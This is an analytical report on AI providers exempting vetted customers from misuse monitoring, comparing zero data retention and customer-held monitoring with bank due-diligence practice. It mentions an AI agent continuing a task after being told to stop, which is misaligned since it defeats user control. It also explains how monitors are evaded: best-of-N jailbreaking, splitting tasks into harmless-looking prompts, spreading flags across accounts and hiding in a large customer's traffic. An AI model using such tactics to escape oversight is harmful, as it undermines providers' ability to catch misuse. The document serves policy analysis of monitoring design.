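# Exempting vetted customers from AI misuse monitoring: what bank de-risking and customer tiering show

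## What is misuse monitoring, and what does an exemption remove?

Companies that sell access to large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, check customers' use for breaches of their usage rules, such as fraud or hacking. This misuse monitoring, which some providers call abuse monitoring, examines prompts (what the customer sends), outputs (what the model sends back) and patterns of use. A monitoring exemption means the provider stores, analyses or reviews an approved customer's use less than it does by default. The best-known form is zero data retention (ZDR), in which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions.

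A law firm that wants a model to summarise its clients' files owes those clients confidentiality. If the provider stores prompts and lets its staff read some of them, people outside the firm could see confidential material. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, describes lawyers at small firms who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but do not know whether they may upload client documents. Hospitals have the same problem with patient records.

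A federal judge in New York gave lawyers a further reason for caution in February 2026. In U.S. v. Heppner, the court held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine (which shields a party's preparations for litigation) covered a criminal defendant's exchanges with the public version of Claude, Anthropic's model (HSF Kramer, *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged*, 2026). According to Lawfare, Judge Jed Rakoff reasoned that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect data and disclose it to government authorities. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that the ruling left open both a lawyer's own use of AI and the use of non-public tools, and that it contrasts with an earlier ruling by a federal court in Michigan. Lawfare also objects that privileged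 files in ordinary cloud storage keep their privilege if the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect them. Still, a firm that has to act before the courts settle the matter has good reason to want the provider to keep no record of its exchanges.

Suppose that someone steals the firm's API key, the secret code that identifies its software, and uses the account to prepare a cyberattack. The requests arrive under the firm's name. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, reports that some recent misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. The intruder's requests differ from the firm's only in their content and timing, and the firm wants no outsider to read the content.

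### The layers of monitoring

Misuse monitoring is a sequence of checks, and an exemption removes some of them and leaves others.

Misuse monitoring starts with real-time classifiers, which are models that score each prompt and output for harmful content as it passes. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, sorts content by type of harm and severity, and its filters act on content that crosses a set threshold. A classifier can stop a request before the customer gets an answer. It works best on requests that are obviously harmful, such as a demand for malware. It needs no stored data, which makes it the easiest layer to reconcile with confidentiality, but its weakness is that it evaluates only one exchange at a time.

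Classifiers keep no record of past use, so stored logs are what let an investigator review earlier requests, although logs don't detect misuse by themselves. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its logs may contain prompts, responses and data derived from them, such as classifier scores, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only after a classifier has found suspicious activity, which leaves no record of anything the classifier missed. For outside models that it designates as "Advanced AI", it logs every prompt and response. If the law firm discovers on the twentieth of the month that it lost its key on the third, a provider with complete logs can still find out what the thief asked for.

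Pattern analysis looks across requests, and sometimes across accounts. Microsoft's system scores how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional, as repeated attempts to get round the safeguards would suggest. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. To see why this defeats a classifier, suppose the classifier stops 99.5% of the variations, each independently of the others. An attacker who sends 500 would still have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.995^500) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but repeated attempts would still raise the chance of success. A system with access to the account's recent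 history would find hundreds of refused, near-identical prompts, which is about as clear a sign of intent as a provider is likely to get.

Other misuse never triggers a refusal. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists attackers who coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together amount to an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI also mentions a danger with no human culprit, in which an AI agent continues a long task after the user has told it to stop.

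Human reviewers handle cases that the software cannot settle. At Microsoft, another AI model usually checks flagged material, and an employee looks at it only if that check is unavailable or its confidence is too low. The employee needs a manager's approval for access and works from a secured machine. Anthropic records each instance of access in a log that its reviewers cannot alter. A reviewer is more likely than a scoring rule to distinguish a novelist's poisoning scene from a poisoner's question, which protects innocent customers as well as the public. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, but it publishes no figure for the loss, so the size of the effect is unknown.

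Enforcement is the last layer. After confirming abuse, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem, though severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. Enforcement stops accounts that would otherwise keep trying, but it doesn't detect new abuse, so it can only be as good as the evidence it receives.

An exemption mostly removes the middle of the sequence and leaves the two ends in place. ZDR removes the stored content, and with it the human review and much of the pattern analysis that depend on it. Modified abuse monitoring, a related setting, keeps customer content out of misuse logs at OpenAI and ends storage and human review of it at Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's real-time classifiers, usage policy and enforcement systems still apply when it lets a customer use its most capable models without retention.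 Microsoft may still run automated review at the moment of use, and may ask a customer to turn human review back on if the automated review suggests severe or recurring abuse. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, whatever the customer's setting.

So an exempt customer is still monitored to some extent. In the law firm's case, the classifier still checks an intruder's outright request for malware. But OpenAI acknowledges that the safety checks it has traditionally run under ZDR evaluate each interaction on its own, so an intruder who spreads the same work over forty innocuous questions may go undetected. Both OpenAI and Anthropic spent the second half of 2026 building customer-held monitoring to address this. Under that arrangement, the provider runs automated checks on records that the customer stores or holds the keys to.

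### Permission and invisibility

After vetting a customer, a provider can let the model refuse fewer of their requests, or it can see less of what they do. Trusted access programmes do the first by giving vetted users capabilities or permissions withheld from others, while a monitoring exemption does the second.

The two are easy to confuse because the same companies may apply for both and the same provider approves both. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, approval reduces refusals but does not include ZDR. A customer can have either, both or neither.

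| | Provider keeps records and can review them | Provider keeps no records |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard refusals** | Neither: an ordinary business customer on default terms | Invisibility only: a law firm with ZDR |
| **Fewer refusals** | Permission only: a vetted security team whose prompts the provider retains | Both: a vetted security team in a company that also holds a retention exemption |

Providers are warier of the bottom right-hand cell than of the others. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* said that access to its more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as ZDR. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, its scheme for security professionals, requires data retention. However, organisations that already hold an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can combine it with the programme, so a small number of customers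 fall into this cell.

Their caution makes sense on a crude model. Suppose the harm from a stolen account equals the harm the thief can do per day multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. Permission increases the daily harm and invisibility increases the delay, so the two effects multiply rather than add. If permission doubles the daily harm and invisibility triples the delay, an account with both is six times as dangerous as an ordinary one. These multipliers are made up, and a good internal security team could bring the delay back down.

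Vetting is better evidence for giving a customer more capable tools than for exempting it from monitoring. Proof that an applicant runs a hospital's security team is a fair reason to think that its questions about malware are honest, which is what matters for permission. The same proof is weak evidence that the hospital will keep its API keys safe or that all of its staff are honest, which is what monitoring exists to check. An argument for exempting vetted customers therefore has to justify leaving their use unmonitored, and showing that they deserve more capable tools doesn't do that.

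### The banking counterparts

Banks have faced a version of this problem for decades. They hold confidential information about their customers and must watch them for signs of crime, but the rules let banks watch some customers less closely than others.

The rules start with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its mandate later expanded to cover the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. The FATF issues recommendations but does not regulate banks itself. Governments write the recommendations into national law, and teams from other countries assess how well each government has done so. The FATF's central principle is the risk-based approach, which means that controls should be proportionate to the assessed risk.

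Customer due diligence (CDD) is a bank's duty to identify a customer, understand the relationship and monitor it for as long as it lasts. For a company, this includes finding the people who ultimately own or control it. CDD is commonly called "know your customer" (KYC). AI providers have borrowed that phrase for their own identity checks, but in banking it also covers ongoing monitoring. A bank's initial check and later monitoring are parts of a single obligation, whereas a monitoring exemption relies on the initial check to excuse some of the monitoring. The nearest banking equivalent to such an exemption is simplified due diligence, a lighter form of CDD that the rules allow where the assessed risk is lower.

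Transaction monitoring is a bank's continuing scrutiny of payments for signs of crime. Software checks each payment against fixed rules and the customer's expected behaviour, and staff examine the alerts. A classic target is the customer who splits a large sum of cash into deposits that each fall just below the reporting threshold. Because no single deposit is suspicious, the bank can detect the offence only by looking at the deposits together. An attacker who divides a forbidden task into harmless-looking prompts is using the same method.

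When a bank suspects that money comes from crime, it files a suspicious activity report with a government agency, and the law generally forbids it to tell the customer. The closest equivalent for AI providers is a narrower duty under US law to report apparent child sexual abuse material. Otherwise, their practice is almost the opposite of the banks'. Microsoft notifies the customer, and under Anthropic's version of customer-held monitoring, the alert goes to the customer's own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that nobody at Anthropic reads it. This works well when a stranger has stolen a law firm's key, but it is less reassuring when the customer is the wrongdoer.

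De-risking means refusing or ending service to customers, or whole categories of them, to avoid risk instead of managing it. A bank may close a money-transfer business's account without finding anything wrong, because it decides the business brings in too little revenue to pay for the scrutiny it needs. De-risking matters for AI because any scheme that sorts customers into tiers, each with its own checks, limits and permissions, puts someone at the bottom, and the cheapest way to handle the bottom tier is often to shut it out.

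### Two limits of the comparison

Banks relax their checks under law and supervision. A supervisor can inspect a bank's files, disagree with its assessment of a customer and impose a fine. AI providers mostly set their own rules on exemptions. They choose the criteria, judge the applications and can withdraw exemptions. For most of Google's own models, the type of contract determines whether prompt logging applies. This weakens the comparison with banks, because AI providers face less outside correction when they exempt the wrong customer and have less reason to drop blameless customers out of fear of a regulator. The banking record may therefore overstate the risk that AI providers will drop blameless customers.

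Banks and AI providers also monitor different kinds of data. Every payment has an amount and a counterparty, the person or firm on the other side. A bank can therefore set a threshold, cap a low-risk account at a small balance, or trace money to the next bank without reading anyone's correspondence. Prompts have neither amounts nor counterparties. Providers can count requests, and a classifier's severity score can roughly substitute for an amount, but producing that score requires reading the text. Monitoring an AI customer is therefore more intrusive than monitoring a bank customer, which strengthens the privacy case for exemptions. The lack of amounts also makes a safe partial exemption harder to design. Capping the number of prompts doesn't limit harm the way capping a balance does, because an attacker may need only one answer.

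## Who can already have monitoring relaxed, and on what terms?

All the large providers already exempt some customers from part of their misuse monitoring. Eligibility depends on the model, the seller and the customer's contract. OpenAI and Anthropic build models and sell them directly. Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) run cloud platforms that also sell other companies' models, so the same model can come with different terms from different sellers. AWS's *Data retention* sets out the rules for Bedrock, its platform for AI models. The table gives the main exemptions as of early December 2026.

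| Exemption | What it switches off | What stays on | Who is eligible | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: modified abuse monitoring | Storage and human review of content | Automated review at the moment of use | Customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme | Microsoft may ask the customer to restore human review after signs of severe or recurring abuse |
| OpenAI: Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | Customer content in misuse logs | Real-time checks; storage of images that may show child sexual abuse | Customers that OpenAI approves | OpenAI can withdraw it for a given model, with written notice |
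| Anthropic: ZDR on older models | Storage of prompts and outputs | Classifier results | Customers that Anthropic approves | Anthropic may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse |
| Anthropic: temporary ZDR on its strongest general-access models | 30-day storage and review | Classifiers, usage policy, enforcement | "Eligible" customers, for internal business use | Anthropic can change or withdraw it, including for misuse |
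| Google: most of its own models | Prompt logging and human review | Automated classifiers | Customers with a Cloud Master Agreement, automatically | No separate rule; the exemption follows the contract |
| Google: outside models it classes as "Advanced AI" | 30-day log of prompts and responses | Usage and billing records | Projects that the model's maker approves | No published rule |
| AWS: ZDR on models that require retention | 30-day storage, plus human review for Claude Fable | Checks for images of child sexual abuse | Accounts that AWS and the model's maker approve, one model at a time | For Claude Fable, it expires on 31 December 2026 |

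### Microsoft and OpenAI

Any Azure customer can adjust how strict Microsoft's content filters are. To turn the filters off or change misuse monitoring, a customer must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and must also meet further requirements that Microsoft does not list. An account team is the staff a cloud company assigns to a particular customer, usually a large one, so a four-lawyer firm that signed up online with a credit card would probably not have one, however strict its duty of confidentiality. Microsoft says some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off, but it doesn't publish those either.

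Microsoft has one form for customers who want to turn off filters, which permits them to do more, and another for those who want to turn off monitoring, which keeps Microsoft from seeing what they do. The first test for both is whether Microsoft manages the customer's account.

OpenAI offers approved customers two basic exemptions, Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention (ZDR). Only ZDR stops OpenAI from saving conversations for the customer to retrieve later, which one of its main interfaces otherwise does by default. Customers can choose a setting for each project, so a law firm could use ZDR for client work and keep ordinary logging for its marketing. Some features do not qualify for ZDR. For example, if the firm uploads a file for repeated use, OpenAI may store it until the firm deletes it, even with ZDR switched on.

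Customers apply through OpenAI's sales team. Approved customers must accept additional terms and are responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe any check on whether they do so.

OpenAI can also withdraw a particular customer's exemption for a particular model and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no employee reads it unless the law requires. OpenAI can impose Private Retention without suspecting anything. Safety Retention is more intrusive because OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI reserves it for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

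Safety Retention has two weaknesses as a backstop. First, OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which gives a customer who is the culprit time to stop or to move to another provider. Banks generally may not tell a customer about a suspicious activity report for much the same reason. If a stranger has stolen the law firm's key, the notice does little harm and may even help the firm discover the theft. Second, Safety Retention covers only flagged content, so an attacker who divides a task into harmless-looking questions may leave nothing for OpenAI's staff to read.

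Neither OpenAI nor AWS extends its exemptions to images that may show child sexual abuse. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may block the request, review the image and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports. So a provider can promise confidentiality and still exclude one category of content. This is easier for these images, where a single one is enough to raise suspicion, than for preparations for a cyberattack, where a single request often is not.

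### Google and Amazon

For most of its own models, Google exempts every customer that has a Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard terms that customers accept online. Customers do not apply for the exemption, and Google does not assess them for it. For customers on the standard terms, Google may log prompts after a classifier's alert and keep them for up to 90 days. Developers who use Google's self-serve Gemini API get even less privacy, because Google keeps all their prompts and outputs for 55 days and employees may read whatever its systems flag, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

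Eligibility for an exemption has always depended on commercial criteria. Under earlier terms, Google Cloud exempted customers that paid by invoice and let others request an exemption through a form. An older version of its current terms still included the form, but the latest version does not, so customers on the standard terms no longer have a published way to request an exemption.

Google is stricter with its "Google Frontier Models" class, which so far contains only Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). Google may log this model's prompts and responses for up to 30 days, even for customers with a master agreement. It stores the logs inside the customer's own cloud environment, where its software breaks the text into anonymised fragments to look for patterns. Google says the arrangement meets zero data retention (ZDR) standards for master-agreement customers because its staff may not read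 their logs. The term can therefore now cover cases where a full record exists, as long as the provider's staff cannot read it.

For outside models that Google classes as Advanced AI, the model's maker decides who is exempt. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains the procedure for OpenAI's main models. The customer gives its project numbers to its Google account team, which sends the request to OpenAI for approval. A customer that already has zero data retention directly from OpenAI has to apply again. Once OpenAI approves, Google stops writing prompts and responses to disk but still records usage, such as the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process).

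On Bedrock, customers using older models often need no exemption. For instance, AWS stores nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer's settings. With most of OpenAI's models, if classifiers flag traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days so that software can analyse it. With Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest general-access line, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. A customer can set its account to allow no retention, but Bedrock then refuses its requests to models that require retention.

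An anonymous start-up using Opus 4.8 on Bedrock therefore leaves less of a record than a large bank using Fable on default terms. These rules depend on how risky the model is, regardless of who the customer is. That makes some sense, since a weaker model can do less harm in anyone's hands. But it doesn't help a provider decide which customers to exempt when they use a dangerous model, as Anthropic had to do in 2026.

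### Anthropic's 2026 retention dispute

Before June 2026, business customers could ask Anthropic for zero data retention (ZDR) on any model they bought from it directly. Anthropic approved some of them and stopped storing their prompts and outputs, except where it needed the content to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still kept the results of its safety classifiers.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and Claude Fable 5, a general-access version of the same model with more safeguards. To make pattern analysis possible, it required data from both models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. This affected organisations that had arranged for Anthropic to store nothing. The terms for older models stayed the same, and consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

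It also affected customers who bought through a cloud company. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, with possible human review. For every earlier model on Bedrock, this data had stayed inside AWS. AWS's launch instructions also told customers to opt into sharing. AWS has since changed its terms and now keeps the data and does the human review itself.

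It is harder to tell who holds the data on Google's platform. Google still tells customers they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. A law firm that has to tell its clients who holds their files would need to ask for clarification.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that retention would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Anthropic still called the policy essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. About a week later, on 19 August, OpenAI announced that it would continue to offer ZDR on its frontier models and previewed Private Safety Processing, its version of customer-held monitoring.

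In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the new models, and that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of them. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not prohibit 30-day storage as such, so Willing's claim that storing the data would have violated it is too sweeping. Anthropic describes more specific objections. A company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data has to notify all its customers and update its contracts. Rules at many regulated firms also restrict who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, so any human reviewer has to be one of the firm's own staff.

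On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its own version of customer-held monitoring, and offered "eligible" customers zero data retention (ZDR) on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. Anthropic kept the 30-day rule as the default and created an exemption from it, although Willing calls this a reversal. The company had designed the system with more than 100 customers and held discussions with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

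The temporary exemption covers a customer's own internal business applications. Some companies that build products on Claude may also extend it to their business customers, on terms they agree with Anthropic.

OpenAI began rolling out its replacement on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Anthropic extended the temporary exemption to Fable 5.2, which it added to its list of restricted models on 9 November. Later that month, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, had entered public beta. Customers could use it directly or through AWS and Google, with support for Microsoft's platform still to come. Anthropic says only that the exemption is for a limited time, but AWS says it will last until 31 December 2026, after which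 AWS will again keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

In August Anthropic described retention as essential, but in September it began waiving the requirement for selected customers, before the replacement was ready. For several months those customers could use some of the world's most capable models without the analysis across requests that the requirement existed to allow. Anthropic may have had good evidence that these customers were unlikely to cause harm or lose their keys, or it may have given in to the commercial pressure it had predicted. Anthropic doesn't explain in its published terms what makes a customer eligible, so the terms don't show which.

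### Trusted access for cybersecurity work

The providers are more open about their criteria when a customer asks for more permission. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which reduces refusals for security professionals, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive tasks such as analysing malware, and both organisations and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, such as authorised attacks on a company's own systems to find weaknesses, and only organisations can apply. Customers with Red access need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model.

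OpenAI assesses an applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It says a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access. Approved customers may not resell access or pass it on to outsiders. After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects.

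Approval gives a customer permission but not zero data retention (ZDR), so the provider can see no less of the customer's activity than before. With GPT-6 Cyber, the customer may have to accept more monitoring than before. A project that uses ZDR must first set up Private Safety Processing, and its requests must come from network addresses on an approved list.

Google applies the same principle to Anthropic's models, where extra permission triggers logging. Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions normally fall outside Google's Advanced AI rules. But when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes refusals for security work, Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days by default.

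### What the eligibility tests measure

Account size, or something close to it, is the clearest test in the published terms. Microsoft requires an account team or an eligible programme, and Google requires a master agreement. There is a reasonable case for using size as a stand-in for risk, because the provider knows who a large customer is, has someone to call when something goes wrong, and can hold a solvent company to its contract. Large customers also tend to have their own security teams. But they have more employees who might misuse an account and more keys to lose, and a thief's requests are harder to notice among millions of others. The stolen credentials that worried Anthropic belonged to enterprise customers. Neither Microsoft nor Google supports its test with figures on how often such accounts are misused.

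Duties of confidentiality come up most clearly in Anthropic's terms. The company says Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. Such obligations are a good reason to want an exemption, and a fair scheme should take them into account. But they indicate how much the customer would benefit, and little about how much harm could follow. For example, a hospital that leaves its API key in a public file has the same duty to its patients as one that keeps its key secure.

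OpenAI lets customers store their data in any of ten regions, but for the nine outside the United States, they must first have an approved control on misuse monitoring. A hospital in Seoul that wants its data kept in South Korea needs Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR, whereas a hospital in Chicago can choose US storage with ordinary logging. Customers storing data in Europe can also meet the requirement with Private Retention or Safety Retention. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the requirement or say that foreign customers are more likely to win approval. Still, the requirement makes customers seek an exemption because of where they want their data stored, which has nothing to do with whether they are likely to misuse a model.

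Far fewer of the terms help show that a customer poses a low risk of misuse. The clearest example is one that limits Anthropic's temporary exemption mainly to internal applications, which excludes much of the traffic from unvetted members of the public. Otherwise, the terms address risk mostly by letting the provider withdraw an exemption after misuse is discovered. That is a weak substitute for checking beforehand, because the exemption itself makes misuse harder to discover.

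The providers may well examine risk in private. An application form could ask how a company protects its keys, and a sales team could check whether the account has a history of violations. *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the request form for Anthropic's new system, states that Anthropic will confirm applicants' eligibility and does not guarantee access, so it exercises some judgement. Providers also have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed list of criteria would help dishonest applicants pretend to meet them. But OpenAI publishes the broad factors behind Daybreak without revealing how it verifies them. It could do the same for ZDR, where its public guidance on eligibility is to contact the sales team.

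## What does a provider stop seeing, and can monitoring held by the customer replace it?

A provider that exempts the wrong customer can still limit the damage if it notices the misuse later. Zero data retention (ZDR) makes later detection harder, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic thinks real-time classifiers alone are enough for its strongest models. Axios reported that even while promoting ZDR in August 2026, OpenAI said it needs some context over time to detect risks. OpenAI was about to launch a product that supplies such context, so it had its own reason to say so.

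### Misuse that shows only across requests

Language models don't retain information between calls, so a customer's software usually sends the earlier conversation with each new message, and a classifier can read all of it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider can no longer see activity outside that conversation, such as last week's sessions or requests from another account.

How much this matters depends on the kind of misuse. If someone has split a harmful task into ordinary-looking parts, the provider needs the text of those parts, or a good summary of it, to detect the misuse. Anthropic gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples of misuse that can be detected only across many requests. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can split up tasks themselves. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report in which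 an agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. The operation targeted about 50 organisations. A classifier applied to one helper agent's requests might have had access only to that agent's share of the work.

Detecting repeated probing of the safeguards depends less on stored text, because a count of recent refusals gives the provider most of the information it needs. Similar wording would help the provider link coordinated accounts, but a shared payment method or network address might too. ZDR covers only what OpenAI calls customer content. The company separately collects "system data", such as account details and usage statistics, which contains no prompts or outputs.

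Stolen credentials fall somewhere in between. Usage statistics might show that a law firm's key is now being used heavily at four in the morning, but they won't show that the firm, which specialises in wills, has started asking about power stations, which would be a better clue.

### What a count of flags can do

A made-up example shows how much a provider gains by keeping even a small record of past activity. Suppose every account sends 40 requests, and a classifier flags 10% of a misuser's requests and 1% of an innocent user's, with each flag independent of the others.

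| Rule | Misusers caught | Innocent accounts hit |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any single flag | 98.5% (1 − 0.9^40) | 33% (1 − 0.99^40) |
| Act on three or more flags | 78% | 0.75% |

The second row is 1 minus the binomial probability of getting zero, one or two flags in 40 requests.

A provider that keeps no record of each account can only respond to each flag as it comes. If it suspended the account every time, it would suspend a third of its innocent customers. More likely, it would refuse the flagged request and leave the account open, so the misuser would still get answers to about 36 of the 40 requests. If the provider stores one number per account, it misses about a fifth of the misusers it could have caught but cuts false alarms by a factor of 44.

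That number contains no prompts, so an exemption doesn't have to remove it, and Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) terms for older models leave it in place. Those terms also let Anthropic store content to combat misuse, so evidence of a flagged request may remain, though the unflagged requests around it may be gone.

However, a provider can't tell from a count whether a particular customer has done anything wrong. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 accounts belong to misusers. The three-flag rule catches 78 of them, along with about 750 innocent accounts, so roughly nine alerts in ten are false. Whoever separates the two groups needs to know what the customers asked. Real flags are also not independent. A toxicologist or a security tester may trigger the classifier repeatedly in legitimate work, so the list would probably contain more innocent accounts than the calculation suggests.

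Counting flags per account is also less effective when a misuser has several accounts. If the misuser spreads the 40 requests evenly over four accounts, the chance that any account reaches three flags falls from 78% to about 25%. Adding the four accounts' flags together would bring the chance back to 78%, but only if the provider knows that the accounts belong together.

Large customers present the opposite problem. If 200 lawyers at a firm each send 40 requests through one shared API key, their 8,000 innocent requests produce about 80 flags, and chance alone typically moves that total by about nine in either direction. A thief who sends 40 requests through the same key adds about four flags, which nobody would notice. The provider could solve this by counting flags for each user or session, if the firm's software labels its requests that way. Because size is one of the main routes to an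 exemption, many exempt customers will be large ones, for whom a simple count works worst.

### The case against keeping logs

Keeping complete logs would let the provider solve most of these problems, but the logs would themselves be a risk. A court can order a company to hand over what it stores. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which compelled the company to produce 20 million user chats. Logs also gather the secrets of thousands of organisations in one place, so a single break-in could expose material from every law firm that uses the provider, rather than one firm's files.

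In some professions, letting the provider's staff read the material can be a breach of duty. A bank that lets an outsider read about a client's unannounced merger may have broken the rules on non-public information, even if the outsider never trades on it. But some customers overstate how strict the law is. OpenAI's documentation allows healthcare customers with the right contract to process patient data under Private Retention and even under Safety Retention, where staff may read flagged content. So OpenAI, at least, doesn't read US health privacy law as forbidding retention.

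Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for storing data "for a meaningful period of time" without explaining why the period should be 30 days. If most attacks unfold within a week, storing data for another three weeks exposes customers for little benefit. Anthropic's announcement contains no data on how long attacks take. According to its retention terms, the company also keeps some flagged conversations for more than 30 days. If its flags are like those in the example above, most of these conversations belong to innocent customers.

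Customer-held monitoring is an attempt to get the benefit of a memory without giving the provider custody of it.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's system starts with the automated checks OpenAI already runs on each ZDR request. Convective, a consultancy that summarised OpenAI's implementation guide, says the system then encrypts the prompt and response from any interaction that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects, and writes them to the customer's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. By its account, the record expires after 30 days, the customer must not set its storage to delete it sooner, and OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

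Customers can add their own encryption key so that OpenAI's key alone cannot open the record. OpenAI's automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates using its own records and may choose to share some with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

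In its August announcement, OpenAI also described an option, then in development, in which it would store the content and the customer would control the keys. Private Retention, the arrangement in its current documentation, allows human review where the law requires it. The difference matters to a law firm because a court order served on OpenAI would produce only unreadable data if the firm alone could unlock the logs. If OpenAI can unlock them, the firm depends on OpenAI's promise and on how hard the company resists the order.

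Recording only selected interactions is good for privacy because much of a firm's traffic may never be recorded. But it also brings back part of the problem that the system is supposed to solve. Suppose someone splits a task into 40 harmless-looking requests and the classifier refers none of them. At a sampling rate of 5%, which is an invented figure, the record would contain two of the 40 on average, with a 13% chance of containing none. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having its classifiers refer requests on much weaker suspicion than they need to block one, but the record would then include more innocent work.

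### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system appears to record more. According to Pogorelec, customers store their prompts and outputs in their own cloud environments, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. Customers set the access rules and can encrypt the data with their own keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic. Anthropic says these systems look for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen or leaked credentials.

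When the software detects a potential threat, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or load into its existing security software. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so a security analyst at a law firm can learn of the potential threat without reading privileged files, then ask a lawyer on the matter to look at the conversation.

When customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are also separate options, so two customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may have quite different arrangements.

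CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports a comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI made in August by Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. About a week later, Anthropic went further than OpenAI with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which the customer also holds the alert. Anthropic's announcement mentions no signal to its own staff.

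| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| What goes into the record | Interactions that a classifier refers or a sampling policy selects | Prompts and outputs |
| Where the record sits | Customer's storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud | Customer's storage on Amazon's or Google's cloud, with Microsoft's to follow |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, with no earlier deletion | Customer's own retention policy |
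| Who holds the keys | With customer-managed keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot open a record | The customer, if it chooses that option |
| What analyses it | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by the cloud company on Bedrock and Google |
| What the provider's staff learn | Category and severity of the alert | The announcement mentions nothing |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case without prompts or responses |
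| Who investigates | The customer, though OpenAI can take action on the signal | The customer |

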